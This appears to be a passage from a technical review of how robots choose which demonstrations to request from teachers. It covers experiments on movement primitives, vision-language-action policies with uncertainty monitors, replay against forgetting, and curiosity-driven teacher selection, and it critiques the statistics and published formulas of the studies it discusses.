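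Least confident, minimum margin and maximum entropy are standard rules for training classifiers. Conkey and Hermans found that all three kept choosing placements on the borders between primitives. A simplified one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two primitives are centred 20 and 40 cm along the table, each with a spread of 10 cm. At 30 cm, both are one spread away and each has a probability of one half, so all three rules give this placement their highest score, even though either primitive could probably manage the grasp. At 90 cm, the primitives are five and seven spreads away, and neither is likely to work. But the placement is about 160,000 times more likely under the nearer primitive than under the other, so the nearer one's probability is almost exactly 1 and all three rules give the placement a very low score.

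The probability $p(z \mid \eta)$ compares the known primitives only with one another, so the probabilities add up to 1 even where every primitive fits badly. Another demonstration at the border also doesn't help much, because if two primitives both work there, neither will become clearly more probable. The Mahalanobis rule avoids this comparison. It scores the placement at 30 cm as 1 and the one at 90 cm as 5, so the robot asks about placements that the known primitives don't cover. The rule is also easier to compute reliably, because computing the probabilities involves dividing by a number that can be close to zero when a primitive has few demonstrations.

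### The drill experiment

To give every method the same demonstrations to choose from, Conkey and Hermans recorded one for each of about 700 object placements on the table, spaced on a grid with steps of 5 cm and 45 degrees. They compared the Mahalanobis rule with random choice. For the other three rules, they only mapped which placements scored highest. Each method built ten libraries of primitives in ten separate runs, learning from 25 demonstrations in each run. For each method, they ranked the libraries by how far the table's placements lay from the nearest primitive, then tested the median library on the robot with ten new placements, which did not have to lie on the grid.

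| Result | Chosen placements | Random placements |
|---|---|---|
| Drill lifted and held | 6 | 2 |
| Grasp failed | 3 | 3 |
| Not attempted because the planned movement looked dangerous | 1 | 5 |

Two of the three failed grasps with chosen placements were overhead grasps in which the drill slipped during lifting. The teacher had also found overhead grasps much harder to demonstrate, because the drill is heavy and the hand has to enclose its head precisely. Better placements would not have solved that problem.

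Ten trials per method are weak evidence. If the choice of placements made no difference, eight successes in twenty trials would split at least as unevenly as six to two about 17% of the time, by a two-sided Fisher test. Both libraries were tested on the same ten placements, so a paired test is also possible, but it gives 12.5% even with the most favourable pairing of the results. The same success rates over twenty trials each would have given about 2%. More trials would not show how much the result depends on the learning run, however, because the experiment compared only one library per method. The experiment makes it plausible that choosing placements helps, but doesn't establish by how much.

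### When the teacher answers "infeasible"

So far, the designer has told the robot which part of the table to cover. If that region isn't marked out in advance, some of the robot's requests will be impossible to fulfil, for instance because an obstacle is in the way. Conkey and Hermans therefore let the teacher reply that a placement is infeasible, which takes far less effort than giving a demonstration. The robot learns from these replies by building a second model from the infeasible placements and treating the whole library of primitives as a single "feasible" class.

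With only these two classes, the least confident, minimum margin and maximum entropy rules all choose the same placement. Their tendency to choose placements near borders also becomes useful, because a wrong guess on the border between feasible and infeasible ground can send the hand into the obstacle, whereas either answer works on the border between two primitives. In the example with an obstacle in the middle of the table, the entropy was highest around the obstacle's edge, so the robot would ask about placements that show where the obstacle ends. This resembles searching for the point where the correct action switches from "push left" to "push right".

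The probabilities still add up to 1, however, so a corner of the table far from both classes can look certain because one class is much nearer than the other. A robot that starts with a mostly unknown table would need a distance rule to find unexplored areas as well as an entropy rule to find the boundaries between classes. The evidence for the extension is a map of the entropy and does not include a count of successful grasps.

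### Uncertainty measured in centimetres

Maeda, Ewerton and colleagues (2017), in *Active Incremental Learning of Robot Movement Primitives*, had already built a robot arm that asked for demonstrations of reaching. Their method predicts the hand's path from the object's position. A Gaussian process, which interpolates between known examples and attaches an error bar to each prediction, estimates where the hand should be at each moment. The selection rule adds the error bars in the three directions and averages the sum over the movement. The result is in centimetres, so a person can judge how much uncertainty is acceptable. Maeda and colleagues set the limit at 9 cm.

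An interpolated path may stop short of the object, so the robot passes the path to a *dynamic movement primitive*. The primitive pulls the hand to the exact goal like a damped spring, while an added force preserves the shape of the path.

In the main experiment, the arm had to reach ten objects, such as screws, plates and a ratchet, on a shelf and in a toolbox. After one demonstration for an arbitrary object, it repeatedly asked for a demonstration for the object it was most uncertain about. Five demonstrations brought the uncertainty for all ten objects below the limit, whichever object came first. In one run, the uncertainty for three screws fell below the limit without a demonstration for any of them, because neighbouring objects had supplied enough information. When the five requests were random, the uncertainty fell more slowly and still varied widely. In another test, a person pointed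 to 18 new goals and the robot decided only whether it needed help. It needed help with seven.

Maeda and colleagues measured success by the robot's own uncertainty, which their rule is designed to reduce, and did not report how often the movements worked. Their rule has the same weakness as CRSAIL's distance rule. Apart from a few fitted settings, the error bars depend only on where the earlier demonstrations ended, not on the paths the teacher showed.

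Kulak, Girgin and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning of Bayesian Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, made a similar objection to the Mahalanobis rule. It measures distance between contexts, so it asks just as many questions about a context variable that has no influence on the movement. They also pointed out that an ordinary probabilistic primitive describes how demonstrations vary but not how little the robot knows. Their alternative learns contexts and movements together and separates out the epistemic part of the uncertainty. For one component of the model, slightly simplified, this part is

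$$\Sigma_{\text{epistemic}}(c) = \frac{d(c)^2}{\nu}\,\Sigma_{w \mid c},$$

where $d(c)$ is the Mahalanobis distance of context $c$ from the component's centre, $\nu$ grows with the number of demonstrations, and $\Sigma_{w \mid c}$ is the variation in movements that remains once the context is known. The robot requests the context where the entropy of this uncertainty is highest.

The new score still includes the old distance. If the model has only one component, $\Sigma_{w \mid c}$ is the same everywhere, so both rules pick the same context and waste questions on an irrelevant variable. With several components, the rules differ because the new score also accounts for which component applies and how much its movements vary.

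Kulak and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated robot that pours from a pitcher into a mug. The context here is an amount of liquid, but as with the drill, the robot asks by setting up the situation, and the teacher demonstrates.

| What varied | New rule against random choice, same model | Adapted version of Conkey and Hermans's method |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid in the pitcher | Better after 5 requests, about equal after 10 | Stopped improving |
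| Also the desired level in the mug | 10 chosen demonstrations beat 20 random ones | Slightly worse than the new rule |
| Also the height at which the robot holds the pitcher | Better | Far worse than the new rule |

The comparison with random choice is more informative because only the selection rule changes. The older method used its own library, and Kulak and colleagues suspect that its threshold for starting new primitives caused its poor results. An adaptation of Maeda's method also did worse than the new method. With two context variables, the adaptation matched random choice after five requests and then fell behind it.

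### Requesting a whole episode from a learner's weak spot

Reinforcement learners, which practise on their own and receive rewards, can use the same query. EARLY, a method by Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, asks for a complete episode with a stated feature. In principle the feature could be anything one can compute from a run, but the experiments used only the starting position. The robot scores its uncertainty about a run of $T$ steps by

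$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big|\,r_t + Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t)\,\big|,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $Q$ is the robot's forecast of the total reward still to come. The score is high if the forecasts keep changing along the way. When a run is among the more uncertain of the latest twenty or so, the robot requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position among them.

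EARLY reached the teacher's level with 60 demonstrations in three simulated navigation tasks, where the teacher was a path-planning program. On the easiest task, it needed about 40,000 steps of practice, compared with 80,000 for an active learner that asked for help in the middle of a run and 97,000 for a passive learner. The passive learner used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the choice of demonstrations may not explain the whole gap.

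Eighteen people then taught the easiest task with a joystick. When they had to choose the starting positions themselves, nine spread them evenly, two picked them at random and three began evenly and switched to random. The other four looked for critical positions, such as those with several equally good routes to the goal. When EARLY chose the positions, the participants needed less than half as much time for the 60 demonstrations and rated the mental demand at 4.6 instead of 9.1. Teaching the learner that interrupted its runs took more than three times as long as teaching with EARLY, and participants rated its mental demand at 8.3. These differences in effort are the most convincing part of the study because they don't depend on which algorithm learned from the demonstrations afterwards. But Hou and Eiben assume that the teacher can start exactly where the robot asks. This is easy when moving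 a dot, but people handling real objects will often miss the requested position.

The order of the requests also affects the teacher. If the learner always asks about the most uncertain situation, its requests can jump from one end of the workspace to the other. Hou's follow-up starts with one complete demonstration, then requests starting positions near the goal and gradually moves them farther away. In a study with 26 people, this took less time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another active method. Afterwards, the participants also chose better demonstrations on their own, including for a task the robot had not guided them on.

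### Returning to places where the robot failed

All these rules predict where the robot needs help. If the robot can try the task first, its failures also show where it needs help. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Mulligan*, found that failures can be highly concentrated. In one case, 95% of them came from a quarter of the starting placements. Their method begins with 100 demonstrations from evenly spread placements. In each later round, the operator puts the objects back where the robot has just failed, then fills the remaining episodes with the placements farthest from any used so far. Choosing the farthest placements works much like choosing the greatest Mahalanobis distance, but uses ordinary distance on rescaled coordinates. The robot attempts the task from each placement, and the operator takes over if it goes wrong.

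Tests on a real arm compared Mulligan with random placements, using the same imitation learner and number of episodes. Pooled over all rounds, success was 46% with Mulligan and 34% with random placements for putting a pen in a holder, 51% and 41% for placing a nut on a peg, and 17% and 11% for routing a cable. Each comparison used at least 300 pairs of trials, and chance alone would rarely produce such differences ($p$ = 0.002, 0.0007 and 0.04). The final round alone, with 50 trials per method, confirmed a difference only for the pen. After a serious mistake, the operator also demonstrated the whole task from the same placement. This gave Mulligan's learner 8% to 28% more human-controlled data, so the gains on the real robot do not come from the placements alone. In a simulated task without these extra demonstrations, success after one round was 86% with random placements, 90% with evenly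 spread ones and 93% when the robot also returned to placements where it had failed.

*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the system choose the room, objects and task as well as the placement. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, proposes candidates. After receiving some demonstrations of each, the system estimates how the robot's error on a few examples from its future workplace would change if each demonstration counted slightly more in training. It then requests more of the kind that it estimates would reduce this error most. An unfamiliar placement is not considered useful unless demonstrations there improve the robot's performance on the target task.

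In simulation, this method produced better robots than random collection did, and on average better ones than eight roboticists did by choosing themselves. The roboticists' choices worked about as well as the language model's proposals without feedback. On a real arm, adding feedback improved average performance by about 25% over the proposals alone. Some of the tasks the model proposes still cannot be carried out, and Dass and colleagues rely on light human supervision to catch them.

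## Asking for a demonstration from the point where the robot becomes unsure

A robot may pick up a cup reliably but drop it on the way to the shelf. If every demonstration starts from the beginning, much of each recording shows what the robot can already do. With a continuation query, the robot asks the teacher to demonstrate only the rest of the task, from the point where it becomes unsure. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this with a large robot policy and compared it with the same number of ordinary demonstrations. The tests of CRSAIL and ASkDAgger did not include this comparison.

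### Robot policies that predict movements as tokens

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and produces movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 demonstrations.

Karli and Fitzgerald used $\pi_0$-FAST, a VLA that represents a short stretch of movement as a string of tokens. It predicts the tokens one at a time, as a language model predicts words, and software converts them into motor commands. One round of observing, predicting and moving is a *step*.

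These models still need extra training for a new robot or workplace. People usually find the tasks the robot does badly and record more demonstrations of them, each from the beginning of the task. The robot therefore has to fail before anyone collects data, and the teacher can't tell from the failures which part of the task needs more examples.

### From token probabilities to a request for help

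To decide when to query, Karli and Fitzgerald used a monitor that *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) had introduced for the same VLA. The monitor receives four numbers for every token. Two are the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely, and the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability. The other two estimate the noise in the data and the model's epistemic uncertainty.

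As with the drill-grasping primitives, probabilities alone can hide a lack of knowledge, so the monitor also uses the raw scores from which the model computes them. If $\alpha_k$ is the $k$-th highest raw score, the epistemic estimate is

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. If both have a raw score of 10, each has a probability of one half and the estimate is 2/22, or about 0.09. If both have a raw score of 1, the probabilities are the same but the estimate is 0.5. The formula treats high scores as a sign that the model has seen a lot of relevant evidence, but they are only a rough proxy. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to make the overall level of the scores match the amount of evidence.

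INSIGHT uses a small neural network that takes all four of these numbers for every token in a step and outputs a help score between 0 and 1. Karli and colleagues trained it in two ways. In one, an expert labeled each step by whether the robot's action helped to complete the task. In the other, the labels recorded only whether each whole run had succeeded, so the network had to learn which steps pointed to failure. In both cases, the score uses uncertainty to predict trouble, which makes it more useful for choosing a query than uncertainty alone.

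On a real arm in a toy kitchen, the monitor trained on individual steps classified 89% of steps correctly under familiar conditions. It caught 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its alarms were justified. A simple threshold on entropy classified only about 48% of steps correctly, and two-thirds of its alarms were false. When Karli and colleagues moved the objects and added new ones, the monitor caught only 43% of the steps that needed help. The monitor trained on outcomes caught just 19% of such steps even under familiar conditions, but it rarely interrupted a successful run.

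### The same number of demonstrations from different starting points

The main experiment used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Karli and Fitzgerald collected new demonstrations for the five tasks on which the initial policy did worst. They let the policy run, noted the first state in which INSIGHT predicted that the policy needed help, reset the simulator to that state and had an expert complete the task. They then trained the policy further on the new demonstrations and all its original data. For the passive control, they collected the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the ordinary starting states.

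They tested saved versions of each policy, called checkpoints, with 50 trials per task, or 500 in total. The table gives the success rates at the best checkpoint.

| Policy | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Demonstrations from ordinary starts | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |
| Demonstrations from the first uncertain state | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
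| Demonstrations from every uncertain state | 68.4% | 48.4% | 88.4% |

The passive learner, which served as the control, also had additional data on difficult tasks and more training, but it barely improved. The two learners differed in where their demonstrations began, so unless the gap is due to chance, that difference explains why the active learner improved more, from 59.8% to 72.4%. The active learner probably also had less recorded movement to learn from, since its demonstrations started partway through the task.

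The control does not show that uncertainty was the right way to choose the context. States from the robot's own runs differ from ordinary starting states even if nobody selects them for uncertainty, and DAgger already benefits from them. Isolating INSIGHT's own contribution to the gain would take a third group of demonstrations, starting from random moments in the same runs.

Reporting only the best checkpoint also favors the active learner, because Karli and Fitzgerald tested 20 of its checkpoints and only seven of the passive learner's, which gave it more chances of a lucky high score. At the seven checkpoints they tested for both, the active learner averaged 64.8% success and the passive learner 57.1%, a gap of about 8 points instead of the 12 between their best checkpoints. The two were equal at one of the seven. About a third of the 12-point gap comes from the five tasks without new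 demonstrations, and this part may be mostly luck. At the final checkpoint, where the active learner led by 69.4% to 57.4%, almost all of the difference came from the tasks with new demonstrations.

A second comparison, in which the monitor trained on outcomes chose the states, is more convincing. Karli and Fitzgerald tested both learners at 18 checkpoints, and the active learner was ahead at all 18, by 10 points on average. Neighbouring checkpoints come from the same training run, so the 18 results aren't independent, but a lucky choice of checkpoint can't explain the lead.

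Collecting a demonstration from every uncertain state took more work and brought no clear benefit. The difference between 68.4% and 72.4% could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.17). The policy trained on every uncertain state was tested at only four checkpoints, and the other policy's best result at those four was 67.0%, so neither is clearly better. Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the first uncertain state may mark where a run begins to go wrong. A demonstration from there also covers the rest of the task, including many of the later states where the robot would have asked again.

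### Why the policy also needed its old data

When Karli and Fitzgerald trained only on the demonstrations that started where the robot first became unsure, the success rate fell to 28.4% at the best checkpoint and 2.6% after further training. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a neural network on new examples destroys skills that those examples don't include. It can happen because the network uses the same parameters for many skills.

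Success fell most on the five tasks with new demonstrations, to only 0.4%. The new recordings begin partway through a task, which saves the teacher from demonstrating the easy parts but means the new data contains no examples of how to start. The policy practised finishing the tasks and lost the ability to reach the point where the recordings begin.

The remedy that worked best was *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. All the policies in the table above had it. Karli and Fitzgerald also tested how much old data the robot needs:

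| Old data mixed with the new demonstrations | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new demonstrations | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Only data from LIBERO-10 | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Only data from the five tasks with new demonstrations | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |

The last row shows an early checkpoint. With more training, that policy's success on the other five tasks fell to 20%, because its data no longer contained any examples of them.

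Another approach is to limit how much the parameters can change. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training objective,

$$\lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,j}$ is the old value of parameter $j$, $F_j$ estimates how important it was for earlier behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty and very small training steps, the policy kept its old skills but reached only 61.4% overall. Small steps without the penalty gave 62.8%. Both methods prevented forgetting mainly by preventing the robot from learning much.

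Other experiments also favour replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that VLAs need less old data than small networks. With 2% of the earlier data for replay, VLAs lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier simulated tasks, while small networks lost 40 to 50. Without replay, the VLAs forgot badly too, and elastic weight consolidation barely helped. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a VLA five tasks one after another on real robot arms. Its final average score was 31.4 out of 100 without replay and 97.2 with it.

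The benefit of asking for demonstrations from uncertain states also depended on how the robot's actions were scaled. Before training, software rescales the action values to a standard range, using statistics from the data. The RECALL results above for policies with replay used statistics recomputed from the combined old and new data. With the original statistics, the benefit almost disappeared, and the best checkpoints reached 61.6% with demonstrations from uncertain states and 60.6% with ordinary ones. Karli and Fitzgerald think the old scale kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

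Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout. The findings are compatible if the main requirement is that all the training data share one scale. RECALL rescaled the old examples along with the new ones. When Karli and Fitzgerald recomputed the scale from the new demonstrations alone and trained without replay, the success rate was zero at every checkpoint they tested.

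### Returning to a moment in the middle of a task

A simulator can restore any earlier state exactly, but a person working with a real robot may not be able to. Putting a drill back at a chosen place on a table is much easier than recreating a half-folded shirt that is slipping out of a gripper. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a workaround in which staff steer the robot into a failure state by hand and then demonstrate the recovery. The states they produce may differ from those in which the policy fails on its own.

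The result for the first uncertain state is useful in practice because, if one request per run is enough, the robot can stop when the monitor raises an alarm and let the teacher take over there, without anyone having to recreate the state. Karli and Fitzgerald consider this closer to real use, although they also collected these demonstrations with simulator resets. On a real robot, the monitor would have to raise the alarm while the situation was still recoverable, and the objects would have to stay put while the teacher took control.

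Many teams let a person decide when to give a demonstration. In the training procedure for *DeMaVLA* (2026), a VLA that folds clothes, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it is likely to fail. This also avoids having to recreate a state, but the learner doesn't choose its own queries.

A teacher who takes over from the robot may still give a poor demonstration. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human corrections of humanoid robots are often hesitant, inefficient or even wrong, because controlling a whole body and two hands remotely is difficult. A learner that treats such a correction as expert behaviour can learn the mistakes along with the recovery.

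### Asking again where the demonstrations were poor

The robot's uncertainty does not reveal a mistake that every demonstration shares. If the teacher always cuts the same corner, the robot will cut it too, without being unsure. *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) therefore bases the query on how well the teacher performed at each point of the movement.

The method needs a quality score for every moment of a demonstration. In the main experiment, a person guided a robot arm so that a probe traced a bent copper pipe, and each moment without contact counted as a penalty. The software averages the penalties over a short window to get a local quality score between 0 and 1. It then fits a statistical model that links the probe's pose to its progress along the pipe and the local quality score.

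To plan its own movement, the robot uses this model to choose a pose at each point, aiming for quality two standard deviations above the average there. If one demonstration was good on the first bend and another on the second, the robot can combine the good parts. If all the demonstrations were poor at some point, it draws a straight line between the nearest good positions on either side and requests a correction.

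It makes the request by slowing down and turning on a red light. With the settings used on the arm, its speed as a fraction of normal is

$$s = 0.4 + 0.6\, l_{\min},$$

where $l_{\min}$ is the lowest quality the robot expects over the next short stretch. If that is 0.5, the robot moves at 70% of its normal speed. The teacher can then push the arm onto a better path, and the arm yields more as the teacher pushes harder. The software records the whole corrected run as a new demonstration. Unlike RECALL's expert, the teacher doesn't have to complete the task, because the robot carries on by itself once the push ends.

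In a driving simulation, all 15 human demonstrations left the road somewhere, but using the local scores led to significantly fewer penalties than averaging the demonstrations. On the pipe, the new method improved on averaging by as much as 27.31%, depending on the number of demonstrations. The comparison used only six sets of demonstrations, though the new method did better on all six. Both methods learned from the same demonstrations, so the gain comes from using them better, not from asking for corrections.

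Eight people taught the pipe task in four ways. They rated LOPAL as less mentally demanding than two other arrangements in which the robot moved by itself and accepted corrections but did not signal where it needed them. In the first round, they also used less peak force with LOPAL than with the more similar of the two, perhaps because the robot had already slowed down. Guiding the arm through the whole task took more physical effort but was about as mentally demanding as the shared arrangements, where people had to watch the arm when they weren't moving it. Heidersberger and colleagues did not test whether the corrections the robot requested taught it more than the same number chosen by the teacher.

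## Choosing between a teacher's movement and its result

After a demonstration, a robot can mimic the teacher's movement or emulate its result. *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011) takes this distinction from the psychologists Call and Carpenter. Emulation may work better if the robot's arm is shorter or weaker than the teacher's. The paper recommends demonstrations that include both a movement and a result, so the robot can learn from either.

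Nguyen and Oudeyer's ball-throwing arm practises in short episodes. For each episode, its algorithm, SGIM-ACTS (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy), chooses which outcome to work on, whether to explore alone, mimic a teacher's movement or emulate its result, and which teacher to ask. Nguyen (2013), in *A Curious Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, presents SGIM-ACTS as the last of three versions, each of which gives the robot more control. In SGIM-D, demonstrations arrive on a fixed schedule, while SGIM-IM lets the robot decide when to ask. A version developed after SGIM-ACTS also lets the robot ask how to divide a task into subtasks.

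### One episode of each kind

Suppose the robot wants to place the ball at an angle of 40 degrees.

If the learner explores alone, it looks for past movements that ended near 40 degrees, blends them into a first attempt and then adjusts that attempt to reduce the miss. To do this, it keeps a small set of candidate movements and repeatedly replaces the worst with a better one. It occasionally tries a completely random movement to avoid getting stuck. This procedure comes from Baranes and Oudeyer's *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013). They found that robots learned faster by exploring outcomes than by exploring motor commands directly.

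If the robot mimics, it still chooses 40 degrees as its goal, but it asks a teacher for a demonstration. The closest one the teacher has might end at 43 degrees. The robot finds the movement parameters $\theta_d$ that best reproduce what it saw and performs small random variations of them:

$$\theta = \theta_d + \theta_{\text{rand}}, \qquad |\theta_{\text{rand}}| < 0.05.$$

It does not try to correct the three-degree difference during the episode.

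When the robot emulates, it watches a demonstration that ends at, say, 43 degrees and makes 43 degrees its new goal. It ignores how the teacher got there and searches for a suitable movement as it would alone. The main difference from self-exploration is that the goal comes from the teacher.

### Measuring progress

The robot chooses its next episode by competence progress, that is, by how much its recent practice has helped. Let $d_1$ be the distance by which it misses a goal before an episode and $d_2$ the distance afterwards. If the episode contains $n$ movements and the outcome space has size $|T|$, the rate of improvement is

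$$x = \alpha\,\frac{d_1 - d_2}{|T|\,n},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ was 1,000 in the experiment. Dividing by $|T|$ makes throwing and placing easier to compare. A squashing function then limits the score, so that one lucky episode cannot dominate. The intended score is probably

$$\text{progress} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-x}} - 1,$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the space has size 2 and the miss falls from 0.30 to 0.26 over 20 movements. Then $x$ is 1 and the progress is 0.46. If the miss grows from 0.26 to 0.30 instead, the progress is −0.46.

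The published formula instead gives progress as $2(\mathrm{sig}(x)-1)$ and defines $\mathrm{sig}(x)$ as $(e^x+e^{-x})/2$. This is the hyperbolic cosine, which has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. The score would therefore be 1.09 in both examples, and the robot couldn't tell a gain from a loss. The name "sig" suggests that Nguyen and Oudeyer meant a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve in the corrected formula. They probably also misplaced a bracket, because with a sigmoid the published expression gives −1 when nothing has changed. Their pseudocode subtracts the two distances in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign. These look like slips in the write-up, since Nguyen and Oudeyer describe the quantity throughout as an improvement.

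SGIM-D deliberately uses the absolute change in competence, ignoring whether competence rose or fell, so that the robot returns to outcomes it has become worse at producing. But SGIM-ACTS also uses progress to choose a teacher, where an absolute value would favour teachers whose demonstrations made the robot worse.

Progress is near zero both for a goal the robot has mastered, where it has little left to gain, and for a goal it cannot reach, where the error stays large however long it practises. If the robot always chose the goal with the largest error, it would keep returning to impossible goals. But it must practise before it can measure progress, so it has no estimate for outcomes it has never attempted. A robot that uses information gain instead predicts the benefit of a query before making it.

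### Choosing a region and a strategy

At first, the robot treats the whole outcome space as one region. When it has attempted more than ten outcomes in a region with the same strategy, it splits the region in two. It considers several random cuts and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$n_1\, n_2\, |I_1 - I_2|,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of attempts on either side and $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the levels of interest there. The last factor separates outcomes where practice helps from those where it doesn't, and the first two discourage lopsided cuts. For example, a cut that leaves six attempts on each side, with interests of 0.1 and 0.4, scores 10.8. A cut that isolates a single attempt with no interest from eleven with an interest of 0.27 scores only about 3.

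The robot calculates a separate interest for each region $R$ and strategy $\sigma$:

$$I(R,\sigma) = \frac{\text{average recent progress in } R \text{ with } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)}.$$

Here $\kappa(\sigma)$ is the cost of the strategy, which was 1 for self-exploration and 2 for any strategy involving a teacher. In 70% of episodes, the robot picks a pair of region and strategy with probability proportional to how far the pair's interest exceeds the lowest interest, then picks a random outcome in that region. In another 25%, it picks the pair in the same way but aims close to the outcome in the region that it can currently reach least well. In the remaining 5%, it chooses everything at random, so it still occasionally tries a teacher who was no help early on.

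With invented figures for five of the possible combinations, the choice looks like this:

| Region and strategy | Average progress | Cost | Interest | Chance of selection | Chance if cost multiplied progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing, alone | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 4% |
| Placing, emulate teacher 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.30 | 30% | 48% |
| Placing, mimic teacher 3 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
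| Throwing, alone | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 16% |
| Throwing, emulate teacher 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.20 | 20% | 32% |

Emulating teacher 2 brings the most progress, but practising throws alone is more attractive once the robot takes the cost into account.

The last column is included because Nguyen's 2024 formula multiplies progress by $\kappa$, which she still calls a cost. In the example, the chance of involving a teacher would then rise from 50% to 80%, so a higher cost would make the robot ask more often. Multiplication makes sense only if a high $\kappa$ means that a teacher is readily available, and she does say that $\kappa$ represents teachers' availability and willingness. The confusion goes back to Nguyen and Oudeyer's 2012 paper, *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?*, which describes the cost as a penalty but multiplies by it in the pseudocode.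 After an early burst of requests, the robot in that experiment preferred to practise alone because of the cost, which is consistent with dividing by it.

### Three teachers for throwing and placing

The simulated arm has one joint. Its 14 movement parameters are seven accelerations and their durations. A thrown ball can bounce back off a wall ten units away. To place the ball, the arm must nearly stop at the desired angle, with a speed below 0.01. Placing is harder because the robot controls acceleration, so it must balance speeding up and braking almost exactly.

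All three teachers are sets of stored demonstrations:

- Teacher 1 can throw, having learned by self-exploration, and has the same controls as the robot.
- Teacher 2 can place the ball at any angle, using an explicit equation, and also has the same controls.
- Teacher 3 can place the ball too, but the robot misreads the last two accelerations as their opposites.

The robot can mimic or emulate any of the three teachers or explore alone, which gives it seven strategies. Nguyen and Oudeyer let it perform 8,000 movements and tested it after every 1,000 on outcomes spread evenly over the outcome space. They compared it with robots that made only random movements, only explored alone, or used one social strategy with one teacher throughout.

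SGIM-ACTS achieved the lowest error in both skills. Throwing was easy enough that random movements and self-exploration also worked well, and the robot relied slightly more on self-exploration there. For placing, the robot learned to mimic teacher 2 and emulate teachers 2 and 3, and it seldom asked teacher 1. Towards the end, it spent more of its time on placing, the harder skill.

Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. A robot that learns only from a placing expert will throw badly, so most sensible mixtures of strategies would beat it on the average of both skills. But SGIM-ACTS was also better at placing than the robots that learned only from a placing expert. Nguyen and Oudeyer did not include a robot that chose among the seven strategies at random, which would have shown how much the progress rule adds beyond the benefit of variety. Nguyen reports such a comparison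 from a later experiment, in which one teacher kept repeating a few demonstrations. This teacher impaired the learning of a robot that chose at random, but not of one that chose by progress.

### Why copying teacher 3 fails

Teacher 3 presents the robot with a *correspondence problem*, which arises when teacher and learner have different bodies or controls, so that the same instructions produce different movements. A short calculation shows how much damage the misreading does. Let $v$ be the arm's speed after the first five accelerations and $\Delta$ the change in speed during the last two. The teacher's arm comes to rest, so $v + \Delta = 0$. The robot reverses the last two accelerations and ends at a speed of

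$$v - \Delta = 2v.$$

The robot's arm finishes at twice the speed it had before the last two accelerations instead of stopping, and the ball flies off. The small variations the robot makes when mimicking are rarely enough to turn acceleration into braking.

Emulation avoids the problem because the robot uses only the final angle, which it reads correctly, and then searches for a movement with its own controls. The robot emulated teachers 2 and 3 equally often, which makes sense because they demonstrate the same outcomes. It only had to detect that copying teacher 3 brought no progress, without working out what was wrong with its copies.

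Real correspondence problems are usually less tidy than two reversed numbers. In the SGIM-D experiment with a fishing rod, a person guided a robot arm by hand, and the software described each joint's path with only four numbers, which could reproduce some paths closely but others only roughly.

### Why copying alone stops improving

Robots that only mimicked demonstrated movements barely improved during the experiment, even with a suitable teacher. Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute this to a lack of exploration, which led the robots to request demonstrations in only a small part of the outcome space. A mimicking robot requests outcomes in regions where it has recently improved. It then repeats the demonstrated movement with small variations, so most of its new outcomes are close to the demonstrated one. Since it has little experience elsewhere, it can measure progress only near that outcome, so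 it next requests something similar. The teacher may even respond with the same demonstration.

The fishing-rod experiment suggests that the narrow requests were a bigger problem than the copying. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, simulated a six-jointed arm that had to land a float at any chosen point on a patch of water. Each movement had 25 parameters, and the outcome was the float's position in two dimensions. After every 30 movements, the teacher looked at where the float had landed and gave a demonstration from one of the areas the robot had explored least. A robot that only copied did about as well as one that only explored alone. The two tasks are too different for a controlled comparison, but a learner that selects its own demonstrations with a narrow rule can probably do worse than one whose teacher selects them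 well.

SGIM-D copied each demonstration only briefly, added its result to the list of possible goals and went back to exploring on its own. After 5,000 movements, its error was half that of random exploration and lower than that of copying or self-exploration alone. A robot that only watched the demonstrations did worst.

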